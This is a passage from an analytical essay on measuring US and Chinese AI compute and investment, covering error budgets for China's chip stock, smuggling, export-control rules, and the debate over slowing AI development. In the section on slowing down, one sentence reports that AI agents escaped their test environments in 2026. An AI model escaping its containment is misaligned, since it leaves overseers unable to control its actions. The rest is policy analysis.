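The Top500, a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest supercomputers, doesn't solve these problems, even though it uses measured speeds rather than rated ones. It ranks machines by how fast they solve a large set of equations in 64-bit format, a level of precision that is useful for simulating weather or nuclear weapons. AI rarely needs that much precision, and chip designers have cut back on it. Nvidia's B300 is 2.5 times as fast as the H100 in 8-bit format but about a fiftieth as fast in 64-bit. A company that replaced its H100s with B300s would greatly increase its AI compute but could drop off the list.

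Entry is also voluntary, and running the test takes a large machine away from paying work. Most of the biggest AI clusters are missing, including xAI's Colossus, and China has largely stopped submitting its newest supercomputers. A fall in China's share of the Top500 may therefore mean only that China has become more secretive. The list also includes only 500 machines and counts them by site, so it leaves out most of the ordinary cloud data centres where companies run their models.

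## How large the combined uncertainty is

China's AI developers get their compute from four main sources: chips bought legally from foreign companies, smuggled chips, Chinese-made chips and chips rented abroad. In April 2026 ChinaTalk estimated each source and added them up. The total was about 2.8 million H100e, with a published range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

### An error budget for China's compute

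| Source | Central estimate, thousands of H100e | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460 | 395–570 |
| Smuggled chips | 452 | 194–1,345 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904 | 560–1,100 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026 | 600–1,800 |
| Sum of each column | 2,842 | 1,749–4,815 |

The bottom row adds up the low ends and the high ends separately, and the result nearly equals the published range. This method is right only if all four errors move together.

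If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out. The root-sum-of-squares approximation allows for this by squaring the distance from each central estimate to the end of its range, adding the squares and taking the square root. On the low side, distances of 65, 258, 344 and 426 thousand H100e combine to about 610 thousand. On the high side, 110, 893, 196 and 774 thousand combine to about 1.2 million. The total then ranges from about 2.2 to 4.0 million H100e.

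The best range probably lies between the two. The estimates for smuggled and rented chips both start from news reports and allow for what reporters missed, so if they missed more than ChinaTalk assumes, both estimates are too low. But some errors offset each other. A server missing from a Malaysian data centre may have gone to China, or it may still be in Malaysia and available to rent, so a higher count of smuggled chips can mean a lower count of rented ones.

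ChinaTalk is also less sure of the total than its range suggests. Both ends of the range are within a factor of 1.7 of the central estimate, but ChinaTalk is confident only that the total is right "within an order of magnitude".

If the errors are independent, knowing the exact number of legally imported chips would narrow the range by less than 1%. Knowing the exact number of either smuggled or rented chips alone would narrow it by about a quarter, and knowing both would narrow it by about two-thirds.

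New evidence on smuggling has already raised the total, to about 3.05 million H100e using Epoch AI's median of 660,000 smuggled H100e. The 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips reported by Nanos and colleagues would raise it to between 3.5 and 4.3 million, depending on the chip models, though the 1.5 gigawatts probably includes shipments from 2026. Nanos and colleagues value the suspicious trade visible in public statistics at $11 billion or more for 2026 alone. At the price of the servers in the Supermicro case, that would buy about 620,000 H100e, nearly as many as Epoch AI's median for all smuggling through 2025.

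### China's share of the world total

ChinaTalk compares its count with Epoch AI's world total of 20 million H100e.

| Chips counted as China's | H100e | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| All four sources | 2.84 million | 14% |
| Without rented chips | 1.82 million | 9% |
| Without rented or smuggled chips | 1.36 million | 7% |

Leaving out rented and smuggled chips halves China's share to 7%. That is still higher than Epoch AI's figure of just over 5%, mainly because ChinaTalk includes nine smaller Chinese chip designers. Together they add about 204,000 H100e, including 70,500 from Alibaba's chip division.

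The world total also contains errors. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected a mistake in its ownership data that had inflated the total by around 1 million H100e. That is about as much compute as Chinese companies owned from recorded sales, but a mistake of that size lowers China's share only from 14.2% to 13.5%.

Mismatched dates can cause a larger error. At the 3.3-fold annual growth that Emberson reports, the world's stock grows by about 35% in three months. An analyst who divided China's stock at the end of March by the world's stock at the end of December would overstate China's share by about a third.

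The ratio of American to Chinese compute is even less certain than China's share. If the 14 million H100e of the five largest American owners include all the chips that Chinese companies rent, counting by user leaves the five with about 13 million, or 4.6 times China's total. The ratio is 7.7 to 1 with every Chinese source at its low end and 2.5 to 1 with every source at its high end. These ratios leave out other American owners and count as American all the compute that the five companies rent to Europeans and others.

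### A second estimate that reached the same number

The day after its count of chips, ChinaTalk published an estimate by Nick Corvino that approached the question from the demand side. Corvino worked out how many chips China would need for the AI work it does, and also got about 2.8 million H100e. The two analysts compared their results only after finishing. The demand estimate has four steps:

1. Running trained models takes the equivalent of 237,000 H100s working continuously. The largest part, about 50,000, is for businesses that use models through cloud services, and Corvino assumed that this demand is about 40% of the American level.
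2. Only 55% of the chips deployed for this purpose are working at any moment, so China needs about 431,000 of them.
3. Training takes about 298 million H100e-hours a year. If training clusters run for four months a year at 80% utilisation, each chip provides 2,336 hours, so training needs another 128,000 chips.
4. Only 20% of all China's chips are in use at any moment, so Corvino divided the total of about 558,000 by 20%, which gives 2.8 million.

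The last step seems to repeat the second. ChinaTalk defines the 20% as the share of all the chips China has bought that is "doing anything at a given moment", so Corvino should have divided the number of chips at work by 20%, not the number deployed. The number at work is 237,000 for running models, or 271,000 including training, which averages 34,000 over the year. Dividing these figures by 20% gives 1.2 to 1.4 million H100e. Even at 10% utilisation, the lowest Corvino considers plausible, the result is only 2.7 million.

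The calculation would work if the 20% meant the share of chips that are deployed at all, but it is hard to believe that the other 80% are in transit, awaiting installation or in reserve. If China's stock grew as fast as the world's, the newest 80% of its chips would be everything bought in the past 16 months, and nearly all of those chips would still have to be waiting. Some chips in China are certainly idle. ChinaTalk reported in March 2025 that companies and local governments had rushed to buy chips without the expertise to use them, and that many had ended up in places without demand.

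The two estimates also conflict. If the 1.026 million H100e that Chinese companies supposedly rent abroad were busy 55% of the time, they would do as much work as 564,000 H100s running continuously. That is about twice the demand estimate of 271,000 for all of China's AI work. Companies are unlikely to pay for foreign chips and leave most of them idle, so either the supply estimate is probably too high or the demand estimate is much too low.

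They may well do more. A reader of ChinaTalk pointed to an official Chinese figure of 140 trillion tokens a day and calculated that it would take 7.3 million H100e, about 31 times the 237,000 in the estimate. This follows from Corvino's own conversion rate of 0.8 million tokens an hour for each H100e, which is only 222 tokens a second. In theory, an H100 that serves 256 users with a 70-billion-parameter model can produce about 12,200 tokens a second, and at that speed 133,000 H100s would be enough. The amount of work is therefore even more uncertain than the utilisation rate.

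The agreement between the two methods is very weak confirmation. Suppose the amount of work could be three times higher or lower than Corvino thinks, and utilisation could be anywhere from 10% to 30%. The usual way to combine two independent estimates gives more weight to the more precise one, so the demand estimate would get only about a seventh of the weight. If its corrected result is 1.3 million, it would lower the combined estimate from 2.8 million to about 2.55 million.

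ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* later summarized the two results as "roughly 2.5 to 2.8 million". The published range for the supply estimate alone is ten times as wide as that, though a reader could easily mistake ChinaTalk's range for the margin of error.

China's official count is a better check. It is close to ChinaTalk's total for chips inside the country if the government counts in 16-bit format. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, labels the official figure for June 2025 as 16-bit, which supports that reading. However, Tao also cites the research firm IDC's forecast of 1,037 exaflops for the end of 2025, and the government later reported 1,590. That gap adds to the suspicion that officials began counting more data centres, although China may have built faster than IDC expected.

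### The same exercise for money

The table starts from Stanford HAI's ratio of 23 to 1 for private AI investment in 2025 and changes one choice at a time. A factor of 0.5 means that the change halves the American lead.

| Choice | Factor | New ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Currency: adjust for Chinese prices | 0.5–1.1 | 12–25 to 1 |
| Capex: count it instead of private deals | 0.3–0.6 | 7–14 to 1 |
| State funds: add guidance funds | 0.25–1 | 6–23 to 1 |
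| Subsidies: add Chinese industrial policy | 0.3–1 | 7–23 to 1 |
| Military: add both countries' military AI | 0.75–1.1 | 17–25 to 1 |

Some of these factors are much better supported than others. The capex row is based on company accounts, although ByteDance's share is a guess and the companies don't report how much of their capex is for AI. Epoch AI puts Microsoft's 2025 capex at about $110 billion, while Chan puts its AI capex at about $80 billion, or 73% of that. The subsidy row counts 5% of Chinese industrial policy as support for AI, but that share is invented. The military row adds estimates from around 2020 to investment in 2025, and its upper end uses the American budget request for 2027.

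The currency range assumes that chips cost up to 50% more in China, but the premium on banned chips can be far higher. Ferreira (2026) reports in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* that sellers there offer servers with Nvidia's B300 chips at five to six times the American price. If Chinese companies spent 80% of their money on chips at such prices, the ratio would rise to about 44 to 1. That is an extreme case, since they buy most of their chips in other ways. *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* also argues that data centres are much more cost-efficient in the United States, even though electricity is cheaper in China.

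Multiplying the factors together would overstate their combined effect, because state funds, subsidies and military spending all add to the same Chinese total, and each changes the ratio less once the others are included. Multiplying the five lowest factors, for example, would turn 23 to 1 into a Chinese lead of about 5 to 1.

Adding the amounts gives a more sensible lower limit for the American lead. China's $12.4 billion of private investment, plus the highest estimates of $36.8 billion from guidance funds, $29 billion in subsidies and $4.3 billion in military spending, comes to $82.5 billion. The American total with the lowest military estimate is $288.4 billion, 3.5 times as much. Converting the Chinese total at PPP reduces the lead to 1.8 to 1. Starting from capex instead of private deals, and including a guess for ByteDance, gives a lead of about 2 to 1.

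Both results lean heavily towards China. They include no American subsidies, and they probably count some Chinese state money twice.

### Definition and measurement

Some of this uncertainty is about measurement. Better records would bring estimates closer to the true values for the number of smuggled chips in China, ByteDance's capex, and the share of American cloud capacity that Chinese companies rent.

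The rest of the uncertainty comes from definitions, and more data cannot remove it. Someone who knew the location, owner and user of every chip in the world would still get several different ratios for the United States and China, depending on the definition used.

| What is compared | US–China ratio |
|---|---|
| All computing capacity, 2026 | 2.2 to 1 |
| Number of AI chips, end of 2025 | 3.1 to 1 |
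| AI compute by user, end of 2025 | 4.6 to 1 |
| AI compute by location, acquired since 2022 | 7 to 1 |
| AI compute by owner, recorded sales to the end of 2025 | 14 to 1 |
| AI compute produced in 2026, in 8-bit format | 21 to 1 |
| The same, counting Nvidia's newest chips in 4-bit | 49 to 1 |

The lowest ratio comes from Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. According to *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026), he credited the United States with 46% of global computing capacity and China with 21%. That total appears to include ordinary servers. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* counts 14.3 million AI chips for the United States and 4.6 million for China, without adjusting for chip speed. The two highest ratios are IFP's estimates for a year in which China gets no American chips, legally or by smuggling.

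The highest ratio is 22 times the lowest. Measurement error in ChinaTalk's four sources changes the ratio by user only about threefold, from 2.5 to 7.7. Choosing the right definition for a question therefore usually matters more than finding a better estimate.

Differing definitions can also make ordinary figures look like evidence of hidden compute. The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) compares China's official total of 1,882 exaflops with the Chinese machines on the Top500 list. By the Top500's standard, the article explains, the official total would fall to roughly 120–230 exaflops, so the number format alone accounts for a factor of 8 to 16. Most of the rest of the gap comes from the Top500's narrow coverage.

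Investment figures are also hard to compare. Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, put worldwide venture capital funding for AI at $265 billion in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). That is less than the $285.9 billion Stanford HAI reports for private investment in the United States alone. Both figures could be right, because private investment can include deals that aren't venture capital.

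A single 90% interval can't sensibly cover uncertainty about both the amount of compute and the definition used to assign it to countries. An analyst can estimate the probability that China has more than 4 million H100e, but there is no meaningful probability that location, rather than ownership, is the "true" definition. It is better to give a separate range for each definition.

### Which rankings survive

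The United States has more AI compute than China by every definition in the table. When compute is counted by user, the ratio stays above 2 to 1 even with all four Chinese sources at their high ends. The United States also leads in private investment, and would still lead if every deal of undisclosed size were Chinese.

The lead in total AI spending is less secure. There is still a lead at the lower limit of 1.8 to 1, but that limit depends on an invented figure of 5% for AI's share of subsidies. Based on the IMF's estimate of all Chinese industrial-policy support, the two countries would spend the same amount at PPP if AI received about 17% of that support. A share that large seems unlikely because AI competes with cars, steel, shipbuilding and solar panels for the same support.

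Several narrower rankings do not hold once the uncertainty is included. Epoch AI finds that Chinese companies together own less compute than any one of the top American cloud companies. This is true for recorded sales, but not for all the compute that Chinese companies can use, which is 2.8 million H100e. Google owns about 5 million of the five American companies' 14 million H100e, so the other four average about 2.25 million, and at least one of them must have less than the Chinese total. That total is probably still below Google's, although the high end of its range, 4.8 million, comes close.

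Europe led China in private AI investment in 2025, with $20.9 billion against $12.4 billion. Adding $18.4 billion a year from Chinese guidance funds puts China well ahead, but adding $7.7 billion leaves China just behind. In military AI, the estimates for 2020 give neither the United States nor China a clear lead.

It is also unclear whether China is falling further behind. It seems to be when compute is counted by where it is located. 何 reports that the United States acquired 78% of the world's new AI compute in the first half of 2026, compared with 72% since 2022. The trend is unknown when compute is counted by who uses it, because there is no comparable estimate of how much Chinese companies rented in earlier years.

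## How policy claims built on these figures have fared

Since at least 2018, officials and analysts have used figures for AI investment and compute to argue for research budgets, export controls and, most recently, slower AI development. Some of these figures were wrong by a factor of four or more, and others were impossible to check. But several of the claims held up, and many of the decisions would have been just as reasonable with a very different number.

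### China's $70 billion

In 2018 VeraLinn Jamieson, a US Air Force general, estimated that China had spent $12 billion on AI systems in 2017 and would spend at least $70 billion by 2020. The South China Morning Post reported the remarks in *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought*. To reach $70 billion, spending would have had to grow by about 80% a year.

Many people took Jamieson's statement to be about Chinese government research. On that reading, it conflicted with CSET's 2019 estimate that the government spent a few billion dollars on AI research in 2018 and was very unlikely to have spent tens of billions. But Jamieson had referred to "total spending for artificial intelligence systems", which could also include private investment, state funds and military equipment.

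Even on this broader reading, $70 billion looks too high. If guidance funds' AI investment rose in equal steps from 2015 to 2023, it was about $25 billion in 2020. Adding the highest estimates for government research ($8.4 billion) and military equipment ($4.3 billion), plus an average year of private investment ($10 billion), gives about $47 billion. That sum counts some state money twice, but it leaves out what companies such as Alibaba spent from their own revenue, so $70 billion isn't impossible. Assuming the same steady rise, guidance funds alone invested about $12 billion in 2017, so Jamieson's figure for that year may have been too low.

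Figures like these supported calls for more American spending. In February 2019 President Trump ordered the government to prioritise AI in its research budget. An earlier memo from James Mattis, as defence secretary, had reportedly suggested a national strategy to keep pace with China. That November a government commission led by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, said China was investing more in AI than the United States. The South China Morning Post noted that CSET's estimate would undercut some of the assumptions behind such calls.

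The US budget did not depend on the $70 billion figure. The government planned to spend nearly $1 billion on civil AI research in 2020, an oddly small amount if officials believed the figure and wanted to match it. The claim made AI seem urgent, but an order to prioritise AI research would have been just as defensible if the two governments had been spending similar amounts.

### Europe's €20 billion a year

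In 2018 the European Commission set a goal of €20 billion a year in public and private AI investment across the European Union over the following decade. The Commission planned to contribute about €1 billion a year from its own programmes.

The European Court of Auditors, which checks how the EU spends its money, reviewed the policy in 2024. It found that the Commission had no adequate way to track progress towards the target. It was unclear how much each member state was supposed to contribute, and the Commission had not updated the target since 2018.

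Stanford HAI put private AI investment in Europe in 2025 at $20.9 billion, a little under the €20 billion goal. Adding public research money or data-centre construction would probably take Europe past the goal, but excluding Britain and other countries outside the EU would lower the total again. The goal didn't specify which spending or countries to count, so a politician can describe the same year as a success or a failure.

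The Commission could decide to spend more on AI without the €20 billion figure, because it controlled its own €1 billion a year and could count it. The larger figure mattered more for judging whether the policy had worked, but it was of little use for that. InvestAI, the 2025 plan to mobilise €200 billion, has the same weakness at ten times the scale, because most of its money is also supposed to come from others.

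### A cap on chips for most of the world

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that limited how many advanced chips most countries could import. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes the rule's three groups of countries. Eighteen countries, mostly close allies, faced no cap. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes were barred from importing the chips. All other countries, from India to Switzerland, got a fixed allocation through 2027.

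The Commerce Department set the allocation in units of total processing performance. CSIS converts it to 49,901 H100e per country. At about 15,800 units per H100, that is about 790 million units.

The rule was meant to keep these countries at least a generation behind the most advanced AI, which it defined as models trained with 10²⁶ operations. The cap alone could not have ensured that, because 49,901 H100s running at 40% of their rated 16-bit speed would complete 10²⁶ operations in about two months. The rule therefore relied on countries dividing their chips among many users, or on its other restrictions.

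A country could also acquire far more than its basic allocation of 49,901 H100e. Purchases of up to 1,699 H100e did not count towards the allocation, so 30 small buyers could double a country's total. A local company that met strict security conditions could apply to install up to about 320,000 H100e by the end of 2027, more than six times its whole country's basic allocation.

CSIS warned that the cap would shrink as chips improved, from 50,000 H100s to about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s or 13,000 GB300s. The number of chips would fall, but their combined rated speed would stay the same. The allocation's share of the world's compute would shrink, however, from about 0.25% at the end of 2025 to about 0.02% two years later if the world's stock kept growing 3.3-fold a year.

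Some people argued that the rule would affect few countries, because the United States already had over half of AI data-centre capacity and, together with the uncapped countries, more than 75%. CSIS replied that this ignored countries planning large expansions. Malaysia's data-centre capacity was due to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts in 2027, with nearly half of it suited to advanced Nvidia chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, that share could run about 1.2 million H100s, or 24 times the cap, although American cloud companies could have installed some of them under a separate limit.

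The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, two days before most companies had to comply. It said the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. Neither objection depends on whether the cap was 50,000 or 100,000 chips, so a better calculation would probably not have kept the rule in place. The remote-access rule of November 2026 has no national allocations.

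### Huawei's 200,000 chips

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. That figure made the controls look effective, but Kessler warned Congress not to take too much comfort from it.

Later counts put Huawei's 2025 total at about 800,000 chips, four times Kessler's figure. Even if Kessler meant only chips made entirely in China, listeners would have greatly underestimated how many chips Huawei could supply.

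The conclusion that Huawei was far behind Nvidia still held up. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* tested it by assuming Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, which it called very aggressive and twice the highest public estimate. That assumption turned out to be about right, but even at that volume Huawei would have produced only about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia. By the same arithmetic, Huawei would have needed about 8 million chips, 40 times the Commerce Department's maximum, to reach half of Nvidia's output.

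CFR expected the share to fall to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, even if Huawei made 2 million chips in the first year and 4 million in the second. Epoch AI's researchers later projected a share close to 4% for 2026, based on 1.5 million chips.

Much higher figures for Huawei describe what factories could produce in theory. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that Huawei's partner SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. This is consistent with an estimate of 800,000 finished chips, because SMIC has other customers and each 910C contains two dies.

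Memory is the main reason to doubt that Huawei will soon reach the theoretical figure. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Together, these ratios put Huawei's output at about 0.5% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 1% in 2028 if Huawei uses only Chinese memory. Smuggling in ten times as much memory as China supplies would raise the 2028 figure to only about 11%.

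The error in the 200,000 figure matters more for other decisions. An official deciding whether to let Nvidia sell more chips in China needs to know how many chips Chinese companies could buy at home instead. For that decision, the difference between 200,000 and 800,000 is very large.

### "No evidence" of diversion

Jensen Huang said for years that Nvidia's chips were not reaching China illegally, and in July 2025 Quartz reported his position that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He argued that servers weighing nearly two tons were easy to track. That may be true of a full rack of Nvidia's newest chips, but smugglers can also move smaller servers or single cards. One smuggler reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s, or $50,000 per chip.

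There was already public evidence against the claim. Quartz noted that Singapore had arrested three people suspected of diverting servers worth $390 million, and that Kessler had told Congress of the smuggling, "It's happening. It's a fact." American prosecutors later described a $2.5 billion scheme in the Supermicro case.

Huang reversed his position at a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) quotes him saying "I do believe that computers are being smuggled". He told senators that he had learned in 2024 of an American investigation into Megaspeed, the Singaporean importer of Nvidia chips. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed didn't want it to look into some of the chips at its data centres, and stopped selling to the company in June 2025. So Nvidia was still publicly saying there was no evidence a month after it cut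 off a large customer. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said that the company follows the export rules but cannot control where its chips go after it sells them. PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) quotes him calling the supply chain "very complicated" because Nvidia sells to computer makers that build the servers. PBS News' *Fact-checking Jensen Huang's Senate testimony against his past comments* (2026) found that several of his answers appeared to contradict earlier statements. CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* (2026) contrasts his answers to a House committee that week with his past certainty.

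Huang's testimony confirms that smuggling happens but doesn't help estimate how much. He gave no number, so his admission is consistent with both 290,000 and 1.6 million smuggled H100 equivalents. He also said that Nvidia was learning about some of Megaspeed's affiliates from the press.

CNAS made a much better forecast in 2023, when it expected chip smuggling to grow from a low level. Epoch AI's later estimates of smuggling, which borrow some assumptions from CNAS, roughly triple between 2024 and 2025. Better detection may explain part of the increase in known cases, but it is hard to dispute that smuggling grew.

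The "no evidence" claim helped Nvidia argue for selling more advanced chips to China and against tighter controls. A single proven case refutes it, even though the total amount smuggled is highly uncertain. That doesn't settle whether the controls are worth keeping. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips provided less than a quarter of the compute available to Chinese companies, so legal sales still mattered a great deal, although Quartz suggested that the black market had made the debate about the controls "largely academic".

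Smuggling estimates also don't seem to have determined when the government acted. Estimates of hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips were public by 2025. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its trade blacklist on November 23, 2026, after leaks about the case had become a scandal.

### Sales that must not reduce American supply

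In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China. The rule that followed in January 2026 limits exports to half the volume shipped to American customers. It also requires exporters to certify that the sales won't reduce supply in the United States, but gives no method for checking this.

In *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), the Institute for Progress proposed a method that separates chips already in stock from chips Nvidia has yet to make. Selling a chip from stock reduces American supply if at least one American customer would have bought it at the price offered to China. Making a new chip for China reduces American supply if it uses the same inputs as chips for American customers, at least one of those inputs is scarce, and American orders would otherwise have used them.

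The evidence for a surplus of chips in stock was mixed. Quarterly sales of the H100 and H200 had fallen from a peak of 791,000 in 2024 to 23,000 at the end of 2025, and Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s. But the typical price of renting an H200 rose from about $3.20 to $4.00 an hour during 2025, which looks like a shortage. Companies may have wanted more computing capacity but preferred to buy newer chips.

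Price also makes the test harder. Chinese buyers were reportedly offered H200s at $27,000, while American online prices were $30,000 to $34,000. Large American customers negotiate private discounts, so $27,000 could be more or less than a given customer pays. The Institute for Progress concluded that public evidence of a loss to American customers was weak, and listed the private information that officials should request.

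It found much stronger evidence for new chips, because the factories that supply the main components were sold out. An H200 uses six stacks of high-bandwidth memory and a B200 uses eight of the same kind, so the memory for 100,000 H200s would be enough for 75,000 B200s, which together have about 1.7 times the H200s' computing power. If memory is the limit, the United States loses more compute than China gains.

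The 1.7 figure assumes that memory makers cannot increase supply at all. If they could replace more than about 41% of the memory the H200s used, the American loss would be smaller than the Chinese gain. But the rule's condition is so strict that even a smaller loss would make the exporter's certificate false, so uncertainty about the size of the loss hardly matters for new chips.

The same study estimates that a million H200s would give Chinese laboratories about four times as much compute as China could manufacture in 2026. That estimate has held up less well. Epoch AI's later projection for Huawei works out at roughly 750,000 H100e, which would reduce the multiple to about 1.3. The sales would still more than double the new supply.

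Trump announced the decision to allow H200 sales before the rule existed, so it did not rest on any measurement of American supply. Sales went ahead, and by late 2026 about 600,000 H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter. The Chinese government seems to have held back more chips than the American supply condition did.

### Can the United States afford to slow down?

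After several incidents in 2026 in which AI agents escaped their test environments, technology leaders and employees of AI companies called for "pacing" the most advanced AI. Parrack, writing for the research organisation Forethought, defines this as deliberately running research and development below its maximum speed while continuing to deploy AI. One objection is that China might overtake the United States, but Parrack replies that America's real advantage is its 9 to 1 lead in compute, rather than its lead of a few months in research.

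The reply contains two arguments that depend on the ratio in different ways. The first is about research speed. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and that this could make its research about 1.9 times as fast. These numbers imply that research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute. The American laboratory could therefore match its rival with about 29% of its chips and use the rest for safety, security or serving customers.

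The second argument is that the United States, with nine times the compute, could deploy about nine times as many AI workers. If China used half its compute for research and an American laboratory matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left over as China (8.5 units against 0.5).

The table shows what happens at other national ratios, assuming that the gap between laboratories shrinks in proportion.

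| US–China ratio | Gap between leading laboratories | US research speed, China = 1 | Ratio of compute left for deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 to 1 (recorded ownership, 2025) | 5.4 | 2.4 | 27 |
| 9 to 1 (Parrack) | 3.5 | 1.9 | 17 |
| 7 to 1 (location) | 2.7 | 1.7 | 13 |
| 4.6 to 1 (use, 2025) | 1.8 | 1.3 | 8 |
| 2.6 to 1 (break-even) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4 |

The research argument fails if the ratio of American to Chinese compute is about 2.6 to 1 or lower. The lowest estimate of the ratio by user is just below that, at 2.5 to 1, but it is an extreme case that uses the high end for all four sources of Chinese compute and counts only five American companies. Parrack also suggests that the United States could use twice as much compute for research as China and still have plenty to spare. This more ambitious version of the argument is less secure because, applied to each laboratory, it requires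 a national ratio of at least 5.1 to 1, which is higher than the central estimate by user.

The deployment argument is stronger, because the United States would still have four times as much compute for deployment at the ratio where the research argument breaks even.

IFP's projection for the end of 2026 puts the national ratio at about 8 to 1, close to Parrack's, but the ratio between leading developers at 10 to 1, nearly three times Parrack's 3.5. By the square-root rule, a gap of 10 would make American research about 3.2 times as fast. American laboratories would keep some advantage until the national ratio fell to about 0.8 to 1, and no estimate puts China close to such a lead. Better data on how each country's compute is divided among developers would therefore help this debate more than another national total.

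China could also deliberately concentrate its compute. AI Futures Project points out that progress depends on how much compute a single project has, and imagines China putting two-thirds of its total into one national effort. Two-thirds of the end-2025 estimate of 2.84 million H100e, counted by user, would be about 1.9 million. An American developer with 10% of the world's compute, the top of the range that AI Futures Project gives for OpenAI, would have about 2 million. That developer would have almost no lead over the Chinese project, even though the national ratio would still be 4.6 to 1.

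Uncertainty about hidden chips matters most here. If China could pool only the 1 million H100e that its companies own from recorded sales, two-thirds of that would be about 670,000, well behind OpenAI. Rented chips are hard to combine because they sit in many buildings abroad and the United States can now block access to some of them.

Other critics question whether today's ratio will last. Rhodium Group estimates that if the United States takes a transactional approach and lets Chinese companies rent chips from American cloud providers, the gap will peak at 7 to 1 in 2027 and fall to between 3 to 1 and 5 to 1 by 2030. With strict enforcement, it estimates a gap of 12 to 1 in 2027 and between 5 to 1 and 17 to 1 in 2030. A gap of 3 to 1 would barely support the research argument.

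Those ratios aren't directly comparable with Parrack's, because Rhodium Group divides the compute installed in the United States by all the compute available to Chinese companies. This method counts a chip in Texas toward both countries' totals if a Chinese company rents it, and leaves out an American company's chip in Germany.

Some replies accept the ratio but deny that it is enough to justify a slowdown. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China*, by Hal Brands, argues that a slowdown also requires serious efforts to secure Chinese restraint. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and others who favour strict controls similarly argue that the United States can safely slow down only if it slows China at the same time.

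Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* questions whether the two countries are in the same race. Chinese companies prioritise wide adoption, and many publish models that anyone can download and run on their own computers. If a factory in Brazil runs a Chinese model on its own chips, the model spreads China's influence without adding to any measure of Chinese compute.

Several arguments for safety measures or a slowdown hardly depend on the ratio. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold lead but estimates that current safety proposals would reduce it by only about 1–2%. A 2% loss turns 10 to 1 into 9.8 to 1, or 2.5 to 1 into 2.45 to 1, so the conclusion holds at either ratio. *America First* considers whether slowing American models would also slow Chinese ones, because Chinese developers learn so much from them.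 If that is right, the United States needs neither a treaty nor a large compute lead, and the compute lead has given it less of an advantage than Parrack assumes.

### How numbers change on the way to an argument

People often repeat a plan or forecast as though the spending had already happened. Jamieson's $70 billion was a forecast, Europe's €20 billion was a goal, and the trillion yuan of Chinese bank support for AI was mostly a lending target. Compute figures have the same problem. Quartz reported that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in data centres in China's western deserts. That plan is weak evidence that the companies have the chips, and an analyst who added the 115,000 to an estimate of smuggled chips could count many of them twice.

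Later uses of an estimate tend to drop its range and can also drop its conditions. CNAS estimated that 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, but later calculations often use only the middle figure of 140,000. IFP calculated that the United States would gain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 if it banned all chip exports to China and nobody smuggled any, but less than 4 times as much if it approved exports of the B30A, a weaker version of Nvidia's B300. The government instead allowed exports of the H200, and smuggling continued, so neither ratio describes what happened in 2026.

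ChinaTalk makes better use of the wide range in estimates of China's compute, citing it as the reason the government should require cloud companies to identify their customers. That recommendation would make sense whether the true total was 2 million or 4 million H100 equivalents.

Similar figures can also support opposite policies. In Freedom Frequency, Dan Wang starts from a compute lead of seven to one, close to Parrack's nine to one, and a lead of six to nine months in models, but he wants Americans to overcome their fears of AI and pull ahead. His disagreement with Parrack has little to do with the difference between their ratios.

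The dispute over export controls depends on how much tighter controls would speed up Chinese chip production, which nobody has measured. Huang argues that they would push China to make its own chips faster. In Rhodium Group's estimates for 2030, strict controls leave the United States with a lead of 17 to 1 if Chinese chip production grows slowly and 5 to 1 if it grows quickly. The transactional approach gives 5 to 1 with slow growth and 3 to 1 with fast growth. Strict controls produce the larger lead if they have no effect on Chinese production. If they cause production to grow quickly instead of slowly, the lead is 5 to 1 under either policy.
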